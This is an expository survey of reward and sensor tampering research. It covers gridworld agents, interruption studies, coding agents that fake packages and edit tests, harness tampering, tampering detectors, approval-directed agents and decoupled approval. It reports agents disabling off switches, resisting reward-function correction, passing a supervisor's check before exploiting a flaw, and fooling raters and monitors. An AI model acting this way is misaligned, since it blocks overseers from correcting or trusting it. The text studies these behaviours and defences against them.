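In the rocks-and-diamonds world, the initial reward function is wrong because it gives +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues report that a TI-considering agent avoids the user and the weight tiles and gathers rocks. A TI-ignoring agent neither avoids the user nor changes the weights itself, and it gathers diamonds as intended.

The second result depends on the map. The agent starts in the top row with a wall to its right, an empty tile to its left and the user directly below. The rocks are further down and to the right. The agent can reach them by stepping down onto the user's tile or by going left and around, which takes two more moves.

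Suppose the episode lasts 30 moves. By the direct route, the agent can have one rock in the goal area after move 7 and the other after move 14. By the initial function, that is worth 24 + 17 = 41. The detour delays both rocks by two moves, which reduces the total to 37. The two agents therefore make these forecasts, both scored by the initial function:

| First move | TI-ignoring agent's forecast | TI-considering agent's forecast |
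|---|---|---|
| Down, onto the user's tile | 41, from two rocks | Below 0, from a diamond and no rocks |
| Left, around the user | 37, from two rocks | 37, from two rocks |

The TI-considering agent predicts that it will gather diamonds once the user corrects its reward function, so it takes the detour. The TI-ignoring agent steps down because that is the shortest way to the rocks. The user's tile then corrects the weights, and from its second move the agent works towards diamonds.

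So the TI-ignoring agent receives the correction only because the user is on its route. If the user were in the top left corner and the tile below the agent were empty, the agent would walk past the user and gather rocks for the whole episode. If the diamond weight were below the agent instead, its first step would accidentally set both weights to +1, and it would then gather both rocks and diamonds.

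None of this contradicts the theorem. An agent that is indifferent to changes in its reward function will neither resist correction nor seek it. Users would have to bring corrections to the agent and keep the reward function where the agent's ordinary work won't accidentally change it.

### Which learning algorithms ignore changes

In a related paper, *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) studied how common learning algorithms behave when the action an agent carries out can differ from the one its policy chose, for example because a supervisor interrupts it. Some algorithms learn to plan around such changes and others do not.

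Q-learning estimates the value of each action in each state. After each step, it updates the estimate using the reward and the value of the best action in the next state, even if a supervisor always blocks that action. It therefore learns the policy that would be best if nobody interfered. Langlois and Everitt prove this for agents that keep a table of values and try every action in every state infinitely often.

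Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses a particular next action instead of the best one. Virtual Sarsa uses an action drawn from the agent's policy and ignores interference. Empirical Sarsa uses the action the agent actually carries out and learns to avoid states where interference will reduce its reward. Evolution strategies try out whole policies and favour those that receive more reward, so they can adapt to interference in any way that increases reward.

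The experiments used two small gridworlds and a test of oversight. In one gridworld, a supervisor may stop the agent unless the agent first disables its off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, but this makes many of its later moves random. In the oversight test, the agent chooses between a simulated and a real task, and can complete either one honestly or exploit a flaw for more reward. If it chooses the real task, a supervisor first checks whether the agent's policy would exploit the flaw in the simulation, and aborts the task if it would.

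| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky | Choice in the oversight test | Reward for that choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes | Real task, tries to exploit the flaw, supervisor aborts | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No | Simulated task, exploits the flaw | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No | Real task, exploits the flaw, but would be honest in the simulation | 3 |

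An honest agent would earn 2 on the real task. Evolution strategies earn more by finding a policy that passes the check and then exploits the flaw. Q-learning earns the least, but Langlois and Everitt consider it arguably preferable because it makes the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

The off-switch and whisky examples show that ignoring changes can be useful or harmful. Q-learning lets a supervisor stop it, but it also damages itself, as the ignorant agent of 2016 might. An algorithm can handle both cases correctly only if its designers decide which changes it should ignore. For instance, they could treat the effects of whisky as part of the environment and the off switch as interference.

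Everitt and colleagues take these results to suggest that Q-learning may naturally be TI-ignoring and some versions of Sarsa TI-considering. That is plausible, since a changed reward function also changes what the agent does later, but the experiments changed actions, not the reward function. Q-learning that trains on the rewards it receives can still learn that flipping a weight increases reward, so the designers also have to compute those rewards with the current reward function.

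*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turned the idea into a working method. The agent learns a model of its reward and an estimate of long-term value. When the reward from a new experience differs noticeably from the model's prediction, the method trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the experience and one without it. It scores both copies with the current model and value estimate, and keeps the experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well.

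The new method was tested in four gridworlds and on three simulated robots. One environment was a rocks-and-diamonds world with a switch that raises the observed reward for rocks to +10. Ordinary learners exploited the false rewards in every environment, while the new method performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. If its estimates of the true return are never off by more than ε, the method rejects any experience that would make the trained policy worse by more than 2ε.

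The method needs initial data without reward hacking to get such estimates. Opryshko and colleagues collected this data in versions of the gridworlds where hacking was impossible, such as a rocks-and-diamonds world without the switch. The method also appears to share the main weakness of TI-considering agents. If the designers corrected a wrong reward function, the new rewards would differ from the model's predictions. The agent would then reject the correction whenever learning from it led to a policy that scored lower under the old estimates.

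### When the reward function is a person's taste

Many systems get their reward from people whose tastes change, partly because of the system. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a person's tastes, beliefs and emotions as a changing reward function. Their "real-time reward" scores each moment by the person's tastes at that moment, as the standard objective does. Their "initial reward" scores every moment by the person's original tastes. This is current-reward-function optimization with the choice made at the start.

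In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user named Bob, who dislikes them at first. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. The best policy for maximizing real-time reward over more than two steps is to convert him, whereas a system that maximizes initial reward leaves him alone.

But if Bob is already a believer when the system learns his tastes, initial reward favours keeping him a believer. If he later lost interest by chance, the system would draw him back in. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Updating the reward function regularly may not help, because Bob will keep asking for conspiracy theories as long as he remains a believer.

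Maximizing a person's initial reward can also favour actions that change their tastes. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that maximizes his initial reward encourages him to write and keeps him writing, even though he then rates every step at −10. The change in his tastes is a side effect of pursuing his original ambition.

In other cases, the system could benefit from changing someone's tastes. People act on their tastes, so tastes are not private in the sense of the first assumption. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a user named Alice asks an assistant to help her eat more healthily. If the assistant is judged by that original wish, it could gain by making her enjoy vegetables or fear burgers. Demski and Garrabrant make a similar point about agents that compute their own utility but learn it from people. Such an agent might drug people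 to make its job easier.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for people whose tastes can change. Each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Under the most cautious objective, a policy is acceptable only if it does at least as well as inaction when judged by every set of tastes the person could come to have. In Bob's case, only inaction qualifies, because his two possible selves disagree about everything else.

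Freezing the reward function at the time of choice works better when the reward function is a program than when it is a person's tastes. A program can be private to the agent, and its designers can say when it is wrong. With a person's tastes, the designers have to decide whether the earlier or the later tastes should count, and the structure of the problem doesn't settle that. Carroll and colleagues show that influence can seem manipulative in one story and welcome in another, even when the numbers are the same.

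### A fixed function with false inputs

Even a reward function that never changes can receive false inputs, as Everitt, Filan and colleagues point out for their chess program. Their theorem shows that a realistic agent will not replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, but not that the agent will leave the chessboard program alone. If the agent can make that program report a win, the original utility function will assign maximum utility to a game the agent never won.

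## When the sensors are tampered with instead of the reward function

Freezing the reward function doesn't protect its inputs. Everitt and colleagues study this problem in a second version of the rocks-and-diamonds world, where the agent can tape fake diamonds over its camera.

### Fake diamonds on the lens

In this version, the agent no longer sees the whole board. Its camera shows four tiles above and to the right of it, and the reward function uses the same picture. The reward at each step is the number of diamonds in the latest picture of the goal area. Each visit to one special tile adds a fake diamond somewhere in the view, and each visit to another adds a fake rock. The fakes stay on the lens when the agent moves. If the agent tries to add a fifth fake, they all come off.

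The board has only one real diamond, so an honest agent earns a reward of at most 1 per step. A standard agent can earn up to 4 per step by filling its view with four fake diamonds and walking to the goal area, while the real diamond stays where it was. Current-reward-function optimization doesn't help, because the current reward function also gives the faked view a high score.

In the causal influence diagram, one variable represents how the camera turns the world into a picture, including any fakes on the lens. The agent's action can now reach the reward in two ways:

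- action → position of the diamond → picture → reward;
- action → fakes on the lens → picture → reward.

The second path may give a standard agent an instrumental goal to tamper with its inputs. The designers of the recommender system could stop changed opinions from affecting the reward and still reward the system for predicted clicks. But here both paths go through the picture, so cutting the arrow from the picture to the reward would also remove the reward for doing the task.

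### Shared and separate sensors

When the agent and the reward function share a camera, tampering with the picture makes it harder for the agent to decide what to do next, because a fake diamond hides whatever is behind it. The diagram shows this as a path from the picture through the agent's next action to later rewards. How much this restrains the agent depends on how much it still has to learn. On a board this small, an agent that has memorized the way to the goal area can cover its lens and lose very little.

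If the reward function has its own camera, the agent can cover that camera and keep its own view clear, so the restraint disappears.

Agents that write software often have separate sensors in this sense. They can read the files and the terminal, but their success depends on whether some tests pass. Matter (2026), in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, asked such agents to set up software that needed a package they could not obtain, for example because it was on a private server. The tests could pass only if the agent wrote a fake package or changed the tests.

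In the main experiment, the agents faked the package in all 16 runs without a rule against it. With an explicit rule in the prompt, they still did so in 15 of 24 runs. In another experiment, a secret key was missing. The agent invented a key, wrote a package that returned it, and edited the expected answer in the test to match. Faking the package is a form of input tampering, while editing the test changes the reward function.

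The systems that ran these agents mostly still recorded success. The best results came from a simpler agent that Matter built, which had a direct rule and a clear way to stop and report the problem. It faked nothing in 16 runs with two models. So part of the problem was that the original setups gave the agents no good way to report failure.

### Rewarding the whole history

A history-based reward function scores the agent's whole log. The latest picture is only a small part of that log, which also records that the agent stepped on the fake-diamond tile four times.

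Everitt and colleagues show that some history-based reward function avoids input tampering whenever a deterministic policy exists that reliably does the task. Because such a policy prescribes exactly one action after each history, the reward function can compare every action in the log with the prescribed one and give reward only as long as they all match. In the gridworld, it would reward an agent that steps up once, steps right once to push the diamond into the goal area, and then stops. An agent that goes to fetch fake diamonds gets no reward, regardless of what its camera shows.

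This is nearly useless in practice. To write the function, the designers need a policy that already does the task, and they could more easily run that policy directly. They normally use reinforcement learning because they can recognize a good result but don't know the best way to get it. A suitable policy may not even exist. In an unpredictable or unfamiliar world, an agent usually can't do the task reliably unless its observations carry some information about the features that matter.

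A more useful history-based function would work out from the log whether the agent has done the task. In the gridworld, it could start from a clear picture, follow the diamond through every push, and ignore any fakes the agent had added. But the designers would have to write a model of the world by hand, including every way of fooling the camera, which is feasible for a small board but much less so for a robot in a house.

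History-based rewards don't prevent reward-function tampering, but designers can combine them with current-reward-function optimization to cover both problems. History-based rewards also need a log that the agent cannot falsify. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* gives the example of an agent that rewrites its own code. Most of its edits are harmless, but two lines replace the measured accuracy with 1.0 before the program saves it.

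### Rewarding the agent's beliefs

Many agents already learn a model of the world in order to plan, so designers might use that model instead of writing one. Hibbard's proposal to compute utility from the agent's model is based on this idea. Everitt and colleagues restate it in terms of belief states, which are summaries of the history with what the agent needs to predict future observations. A belief state might be a list of probabilities for where the diamond is, or the internal state of a neural network. A belief-based reward function takes this summary as input instead of the picture.

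Suppose the agent has covered its view with four fake diamonds. If its model is good, it predicts that trying to add a fifth would clear the lens and reveal an empty goal area. Its belief state therefore represents the real diamond as being somewhere else, and a reward function that interprets that belief state correctly gives no reward.

Hibbard worked through a small example in which the agent has to guess a hidden value. The world has three variables, s, r and v, each true or false, which change at every step:

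- s becomes true if exactly one of the previous r and v was true, and false otherwise, but with probability 0.01 it takes the opposite value;
- r takes the previous value of s;
- v takes the previous value of r.

The agent observes s and v and gets a utility of 1 whenever its guess matches r. It can also replace its observations with any values. If it leaves them alone, it always knows r, because r is the value of s one step earlier. If it replaces them, it has to predict s from the rules, and the 1% errors accumulate. After a hundred steps without real observations, its guess would be right only about 66% of the time, so the agent leaves its observations alone.

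Hibbard notes an exception in which s never takes the opposite value, so an agent that had learned the rules could predict everything and would no longer need to observe. Such an agent would neither lose nor gain anything by replacing its observations.

The utility function also has to refer to the right part of the model. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that defining utility on the state of the world does not prevent tampering if the part of that state it depends on is the agent's own reward signal. In the gridworld, rewarding the agent for believing that the camera shows a diamond would encourage tampering as much as rewarding it for the image itself.

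### When the model changes

Belief-based rewards create a new problem if the agent's model changes. Suppose a belief state consists of two numbers, which in the current model are the probability that the diamond is in the goal area and the probability that it is not. The designers set the reward equal to the first number, so an agent that is 90% sure the diamond is there has the belief state (0.9, 0.1) and gets a reward of 0.9.

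After further training, a new model might store the same two probabilities in the opposite order. A 90% confidence would then be (0.1, 0.9), and the agent would get a reward of 0.1. The agent would now have the opposite goal and could raise its reward by taking the diamond out of the goal area, even though neither the world nor the reward function has changed.

This is another case of time-inconsistency, and the agent's incentives depend on how it plans. Everitt and colleagues assume that the reward function is fixed and that the model is private, so the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. A TI-considering agent, which plans for changes in its later behaviour, may then have an instrumental goal to preserve its model, which could give it a reason to resist useful training. It could also accept a new model if someone made a matching change to the reward function. A TI-ignoring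 agent, which plans as if its current model will stay in place, has no instrumental goal to influence the model.

### What belief-based rewards require

The reward function has to be based on a correct interpretation of the agent's beliefs. If the interpretation is wrong for some belief states, the agent can game the reward function by getting into them. A TI-ignoring agent has no incentive to scramble its own model, so the relation between the world and its beliefs should stay stable enough for people to study. This makes the beliefs interpretable in principle, but people still have to work out what they mean. Errors in the model also carry over into the utility function, as *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) acknowledges.

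The agent's beliefs also have to include the facts that matter for the task. If a model learns by predicting observations, representing something that no future observation could reveal doesn't improve its predictions. In the gridworld, the agent can clear its lens, so keeping track of the real diamond does improve them. If the fakes were permanent and covered the whole view, the diamond's position would not affect any later picture, and the model could stop representing it.

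*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes a similar limit for companies that monitor AI systems. A failure that none of their measurements detects stays hidden until they add a new measurement, someone reviews the outputs directly, or the failure causes visible harm elsewhere. Designers can reduce this problem by rewarding the agent only when it is clear that it has done the task. The agent then has a reason to produce observations that reveal the result, if such observations are possible.

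The table compares the three kinds of reward in the gridworld. It assumes that the belief-based function meets both conditions.

| The reward depends on | Four fakes, no real diamond in the goal area | One real diamond, no fakes | What the designers have to supply | Refers to a latent state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The latest picture | Up to 4 | 1 | A way to count diamonds in a picture | No |
| The history | 0 | 1 | A policy that does the task, or a hand-written model | No |
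| The agent's beliefs | About 0 | About 1 | A way to find the diamond in the agent's beliefs | Yes, through the model |

A belief state cannot contain more information than the history it summarizes, so any task that a belief-based function can capture can also be captured by some history-based function. Beliefs are easier to use in practice because the agent has already summarized the history. But the designers then have to identify which part of a learned model represents the diamond, a step that an objective on observations was meant to avoid.

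### Detecting tampering from a model's internals

Researchers have tested whether a model's internal state reveals that someone has tampered with a measurement. The standard test comes from *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023). Each example has several measurements of the same outcome. The measurements are all correct in a trusted set, but in a larger untrusted set they are sometimes all positive even though the outcome is bad. The detector isn't told when this happens and has to separate the fake positives from the real ones.

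One of the datasets consists of short Python programs that may remove a diamond from a vault. Three measurements check the vault's maximum shine, its maximum hardness and whether its printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one fake positive, the program replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock and changes the vault's code so that the shine and the description always look right. In the untrusted training data, 10% of the programs are fake positives and 40% are real positives.

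A method called probing for evidence of tampering looks for attempts that only partly worked:

1. Researchers train a language model to predict the measurements.
2. They collect the untrusted examples in which some measurements are positive and others negative, a sign that something like tampering has happened.
3. They train a simple classifier on the model's internal activations to tell these examples from the trusted ones.
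4. They apply the classifier to examples in which every measurement is positive.

The score is AUROC, here the chance that the detector ranks a random real positive above a random fake one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) reran the method and got 0.985 on the diamond programs and 0.961 on a set of stories about an AI that may deceive its auditor. The 2023 figures were 0.95 and 0.86, but they suspect that the difference comes from details of the starting model and warn against comparing the two sets of results directly.

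This probe needs examples of failed tampering, which a capable agent might not produce. Daniels and colleagues propose ACE, a method that doesn't need such examples. It trains two classifiers that both fit the trusted data, then finds the untrusted examples on which they disagree most and trains them to disagree more confidently there. Ideally, one classifier learns whether the measurements are positive and the other learns whether the diamond is there. ACE came within 0.01 of the probe on the diamond programs. On the stories, it beat the simple baselines but not the probe.

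ACE needs an assumption about how often the two classifiers should disagree. The researchers set this rate to at least 10%, and about 10% of the untrusted examples were fake positives. Nobody would know the share of fake positives in a real deployment. The models were small, with 350 million and about 1 billion parameters.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained detectors to flag when a model's internal features differ from those seen in training. Some detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. They conclude that the technique may be useful in low-stakes settings but is not ready for high-stakes ones.

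A detector could also remove the incentive to tamper if designers withheld the reward whenever it flagged a fake positive. The detector would then be part of the reward function, and the agent could gain by fooling it. The benchmark doesn't test this, because its examples are fixed and no agent is trying to fool the detector. The forum post *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* treats tampering detection as a special case of eliciting latent knowledge, getting a model to reveal what it knows but its overseers don't.

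### Detecting tampering from the record

Detectors that read only the transcript are easier to use because they don't need access to a model's internals. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) combined eleven public datasets of reward hacking and tested six language models as detectors on 5,021 transcripts. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.962 and classified 93% of the transcripts correctly.

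The four stronger models with complete results were 98–100% accurate on what the benchmark calls reward tampering. This category covers changes to the code that computes the score, so it corresponds to reward-function tampering. The same models were only 54–72% accurate on environment exploitation, such as changing a timeout so that a check passes. This category is closer to input tampering, but the benchmark has at most 43 examples of it.

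Long tasks with tools were also harder. Accuracy was 10.7–15.9 percentage points lower on the two datasets of this kind than on the others, and the share of hacks that the models caught was about 25–28 points lower. Quan and colleagues point out that these datasets differ from the others in many ways, so task length may not be the cause. A detector of this type also can't use a fact about the environment unless it appears in the transcript.

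Self-improving agents leave a more detailed record, because every change to their code is visible. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* tests detectors on real code changes with extra edits inserted. Each harmful edit has a harmless counterpart in the same place with the same apparent purpose, so a detector can't succeed just by noticing a change to the scoring code. On 1,765 such samples, the best model, Claude Opus 5, was 90.4% accurate. GPT-5.6 Luna reached 89.6% at about 3% of the cost.

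The researchers then used GPT-5.6 Luna to check published runs of five self-improving systems. It flagged tampering in 18% of one system's iterations and 85% of another's, with the other three in between. These runs have no verified labels, and in the earlier test the model flagged about 6% of harmless edits when it had to find the tampering itself, so some of the flagged cases are probably false alarms, especially in iterations with many edits.

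## Approval-directed agents and decoupled approval

Detectors look for tampering after the agent has done it. An overseer could instead judge each action before the agent takes it, and so before the action can influence the judgement. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano based a design on this kind of judgement in *Approval directed agents* (2014). His agent takes the action its overseer would rate highest, rather than looking for the one with the best outcome.

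### Choosing actions by their expected rating

Christiano's agent repeats two steps:

1. For each available action, it estimates the rating the overseer would give after considering the action at length.
2. It takes the action with the highest expected rating.

This rating is the overseer's approval. An overseer should give a higher rating to the action they expect to have better consequences. The ratings therefore already reflect expected consequences, and the agent doesn't have to plan for later ratings.

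In the gridworld with fake diamonds, a standard agent walks to the fake-diamond tile because four fake diamonds on the lens will raise its later rewards. An approval-directed agent considers only how the overseer would rate the step onto the tile. The overseer gives that step a low rating if they know what the tile does. Otherwise, they rate it like any other step, so the agent has no reason to seek or avoid the tile.

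The overseer also has to choose ratings that account for the agent's uncertainty, because the agent often doesn't know which rating to expect. In one of Christiano's examples, an agent is about to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes the overseer knows whether the bridge will hold. If the overseer always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to the rest, driving has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so the agent drives. Christiano suggests that the overseer should penalize needless caution only slightly. Suppose staying put gets 0.995 when the bridge is safe and 1 when it isn't. Its expected rating is then about 0.995, which is higher than the 0.99 for driving, so the agent stays. The overseer can also reserve high ratings for crossings that the agent knew to be safe.

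### What the overseer has to know

Rating an action is easier than specifying which futures are good. Suppose one of two boxes contains a diamond, and the agent's evidence gives a 70% chance that it is in the left one. An overseer who knows this evidence can guide the agent well by rating the left box higher, without finding out where the diamond is. But the overseer needs all of the agent's evidence, which is difficult to get when the agent knows more than the overseer.

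Christiano accepts that an approval-directed agent's performance is limited by the weaker of the agent and its overseer, because the agent takes an action only when it looks good to both. For example, an approval-directed chess program plays the moves its overseer thinks are good, which may not be the best ones.

Christiano's main answer is that the rating is hypothetical. The agent predicts the rating the overseer would give after hours of thought, with assistants, powerful computers and hindsight, while the real overseer does something else. The overseer can also rate very small decisions. In chess, these might be choices about which line of play to examine next, and billions of sensible choices could add up to much better play than the overseer's own.

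An approval-directed agent could also advise the overseer of a more capable successor, and that successor could then do the same for the next agent. Christiano later developed this idea into iterated amplification, in which people and their AI assistants together train each new system.

The hypothetical rating fails the log test for latent states because the log contains only the ratings the overseer typed. The original objective is therefore defined on a hidden fact about the overseer's judgement. Designers can avoid this by training a model on the logged ratings and having the agent maximize that model's output, which an engineer can recompute. However, the agent then loses the benefit of the overseer's imagined hours of thought, except where the typed ratings already reflect such thought.

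### Mistakes and corrections

Christiano expects mistakes in this design to do less damage than mistakes in a goal. If a bored overseer rates actions superficially, the agent does mediocre work, and people soon notice. But an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the problem from anyone who might fix it.

Approval-directed agents should also be easier to correct. A TI-considering agent plans for changes in its reward function, so it may protect a wrong reward function from correction. An approval-directed agent accepts a change to its design, or even a new overseer, whenever the present overseer would approve. The agent's stability therefore depends on the overseer's. If someone persuades the overseer to hand control to a manipulator, the agent will cooperate.

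### Actions that fool the rater

The expectation of small mistakes assumes that the agent doesn't look for the overseer's errors. Christiano acknowledges that an overseer may overrate an action because they don't understand it, and that an agent maximizing approval might find and take that action.

Suppose an overseer rates a million possible actions and makes one mistake, giving a disastrous action a rating of 1. The other ratings are all correct, and none is above 0.9. An agent that compares all million actions will choose the disastrous one, but an agent that compares three drawn at random has only a 3 in a million chance of considering it. A rare rating error is therefore more likely to cause harm when the agent searches more thoroughly.

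The danger is greater for complicated actions, such as long messages or computer programs, because there are many more ways to mislead the overseer who reads them. Using the current overseer instead of a future one doesn't help, since the current overseer is the one making the mistake.

Designers could limit the search by having the agent propose only a few actions, but they would then have to trust the process that generates the proposals. If training rewarded that process for highly rated proposals, it may have learned to make misleading ones. Designers could also ask for approval of single steps instead of whole plans, which leaves less room for a misleading description but makes it harder to see where the steps are leading.

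A better-equipped overseer would make fewer mistakes. AI assistants could point out flaws in a proposed action, and the overseer might need to be only slightly more capable than the agent. This is the hope behind iterated amplification, and it requires assistants that don't share the agent's incentives to mislead.

Christiano's reply is to apply approval to the agent's thinking as well. The agent would perform a calculation because the overseer would approve of it, and no sensible overseer would approve of a search for the overseer's own blind spots. The regress ends at the lowest level, where the program executes its next instruction without deciding whether to. But an overseer can misjudge a step of reasoning too, and designers would need much more control over a model's internal steps than training on its outputs gives them. Christiano listed how hard it is to build an agent without goal-directed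 parts as probably the most important open question.

### Approval without iterated amplification

Steven Byrnes doubts that iterated amplification would produce very capable systems, but defends approval-direction without it in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026). His argument builds on Abram Demski's comparison in *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018). In what Demski calls the easy problem of wireheading, an agent can gain by manipulating its own reward system. Dewey's observation-utility maximizer solves this problem by judging plans with its current utility function. In the hard problem, the agent can gain by manipulating the people whose judgement defines its goal.

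Approval-direction addresses the hard problem in a similar way, by having the current human overseer judge plans. A plan to brainwash the overseer would produce high ratings afterwards, but the overseer judges it before being brainwashed and gives it a low rating.

No person could inspect the billions of plans that a capable agent might consider, so the agent needs a learned model of the overseer. Byrnes argues that people already have something like this in their heads. Suppose Alex takes pride in being honest because Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex would love Hugh's approval and could probably get it by deceiving him. But the Hugh in Alex's imagination judges the plan as soon as Alex thinks of it, regardless of what the real Hugh would later believe. This imagined Hugh disapproves, so Alex is less likely to go through with the plan.

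If this account of pride is right, a capable mind can at least sometimes judge its plans by whether an imagined overseer would approve. Byrnes concedes that other motives can outweigh the imagined disapproval, and identifies two unsolved problems that the essay offers no plan for solving. The learned model of the overseer may come to differ from the real one, and the mind may be unable to use it to judge ideas that the overseer doesn't understand, such as a new approach to nanotechnology.

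The first problem is more serious for a machine that searches hard, because it could look for plans that its model of the overseer wrongly rates highly. This is the million-actions problem again, inside the agent. A commenter on the essay raises a related worry, that nothing would correct imagined approval once it diverged from what is good. Human pride is therefore useful evidence that this kind of motivation can exist, but weak evidence that it would survive strong optimization.

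### Learning from ratings the agent can change

Training an agent on real ratings creates another problem. The agent usually gets feedback only on the action it has just taken, so if that action changes the rating process, the agent never gets an unaltered rating of it.

One solution is to have a supervisor rate a description of each action before the agent carries it out. A tampering action then happens too late to affect its own rating. But the agent has to wait for a person at every step, which makes this impractical.

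Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, get a similar effect without the wait. At each step, their agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, the taken action, and asks for approval of the other, the query. It learns only from the feedback on the query. If the taken action tampers with that feedback, the query that benefits is usually a different action.

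Uesato and colleagues describe decoupled approval as a form of approval-direction, since Christiano's agent could also receive ratings of actions it hadn't taken. Counterfactual oracles use a related separation, in which they are scored only on answers that nobody reads.

### Why equal corruption cancels

Let s be the current state, a the taken action, k the query, and δ(s, k) the overseer's true approval of the query. The taken action leads to a new state s′, in which tampering may have added an amount c(s′) to the feedback. The agent observes

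observed feedback = δ(s, k) + c(s′).

The proof requires the added amount to be the same for every query. It can depend on what the agent did, but not on what the agent asked about. A button that adds 10 to every rating meets this requirement.

The main version of the method uses policy gradients, which adjust a policy's parameters θ to make actions with high feedback more likely. After each step, the update is

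θ ← θ + α × observed feedback × ∇ log π(k | s),

where α is the learning rate, π(k | s) is the probability that the policy picks k in state s, and the gradient ∇ is the direction in parameter space that makes k more likely. The ordinary algorithm uses the same formula with k equal to a.

On average, the update without the learning rate has two parts:

E[δ(s, k) ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c(s′)] × E[∇ log π(k | s)].

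The second part is a product of two averages because the corruption depends on the taken action, which the agent chose independently of the query. The last factor is always zero because a policy's probabilities add up to 1. Making some queries more likely therefore makes others less likely, and these changes cancel when weighted by how often the policy picks each query. This leaves only the first part, which is the average update the agent would get from uncorrupted feedback.

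The overseer doesn't need to recognize tampering for this to work. The result concerns averages, though, so large corruptions still make individual updates noisier.

### An example with numbers

Suppose an agent can work or tamper. The overseer rates work 1 and tampering 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever feedback the agent receives.

In ordinary training on approval, the agent receives 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. It would learn this even if tampering worked only one time in five, as long as each success added more than 5.

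Now suppose the agent uses decoupled approval and takes each action half the time. Whichever action it asks about, it has a 50% chance of tampering at the same time, which adds 5 on average. Queries about work therefore average 1 + 5 = 6, and queries about tampering average 0 + 5 = 5. If the agent tampers with some other probability p, the averages are 1 + 10p and 10p, so the average for work is always higher by 1.

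The update rule gives the same answer. Let the policy have one parameter that makes work more likely. When both actions have probability one half, the gradient is +½ for a query about work and −½ for a query about tampering. The average updates, before multiplying by the learning rate, are:

- honest feedback: ½ × 1 × ½ − ½ × 0 × ½ = 0.25;
- decoupled approval: ½ × 6 × ½ − ½ × 5 × ½ = 0.25;
- ordinary training on approval: ½ × 1 × ½ − ½ × 10 × ½ = −2.25.

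The result changes if only queries about tampering receive the 10. Queries about work then average 1, while queries about tampering average 10p, which is higher when p exceeds 0.1.

| Training method | Chance that the agent tampers | Average feedback on work | Average feedback on tampering | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary approval | Any | 1 | 10 | Tampering |
| Decoupled, 10 added to every query | 50% | 6 | 5 | Work |
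| Decoupled, 10 added only to queries about tampering | 50% | 1 | 5 | Tampering |
| Decoupled, 10 added only to queries about tampering | 5% | 1 | 0.5 | Work |

Decoupling still helps in the last case. It pushes an agent that starts out tampering 5% of the time towards work, whereas ordinary training would reinforce tampering every time it occurred.

### The same feedback, different policies

Uesato and colleagues also made a decoupled version of Q-learning, which updates its estimate for an action whenever the agent queries that action. The algorithm includes a correction. When the researchers left it out, the agent could still learn to tamper, even though the query does not influence the corruption.

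The cause is that the policy changes during training. Suppose the agent in the example goes through two equally long phases. It picks tampering 90% of the time in the first and 10% in the second, both for the actions it takes and for the actions it asks about. Tampering then adds 9 to the average feedback in the first phase and 1 in the second.

| | Average feedback on work | Average feedback on tampering |
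|---|---|---|
| Phase with 90% tampering | 10 | 9 |
| Phase with 10% tampering | 2 | 1 |
| All queries pooled | 2.8 | 8.2 |
| Both phases weighted equally | 6 | 5 |

Work scores 1 higher than tampering in each phase. But most queries about tampering come from the phase with inflated feedback, and most queries about work come from the other phase, so pooling the two makes tampering look much better. The policy is a confounder because it influences both the query and the action taken.

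The correction, known as importance sampling, makes an update larger when the policy was unlikely to pick that query, so rare queries count for as much as common ones. Uesato and colleagues prove that, with this correction, the difference between the estimates for any two actions converges to the difference in their true approval. The proof covers the case where the agent keeps a table of estimates and the feedback for every query is shifted by the same amount.

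They ran each algorithm 100 times on a small problem with the same ratings and corruption as in the example. Corrected Q-learning favoured work more than 80% of the time in 98% of runs. Without the correction, this happened in 15% of runs, and with ordinary approval it never happened. The policy-gradient version, whose formula already includes the necessary weighting, reached the same threshold in 95% of runs. It failed when its starting policy favoured tampering so strongly that it rarely tried work.

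The corrected and uncorrected algorithms receive feedback from the same function but learn different policies. A causal influence diagram of a single step would show no path from the query to the corruption for either algorithm. Such a diagram describes what an agent would gain if it optimized its objective, but a learning algorithm may optimize something else. Designers therefore have to check the algorithm as well as the objective.

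### The REALab test

The 2020 experiments used REALab, a simulated 3D world that Kumar and colleagues designed to make tampering physically possible. The agent receives feedback only through objects in the world. Each feedback value is the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw. Moving one block changes the next piece of feedback, while moving the other changes all later feedback.

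In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 each. It can also stand on a sensor to unlock a door and reach a large apple worth 10, which ends the episode. The best strategy is to collect the small apples first.

Uesato and colleagues simulated the overseer with a neural network trained on the task with secure rewards. The network rated each action by its long-term value compared with the average action, without checking for tampering. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

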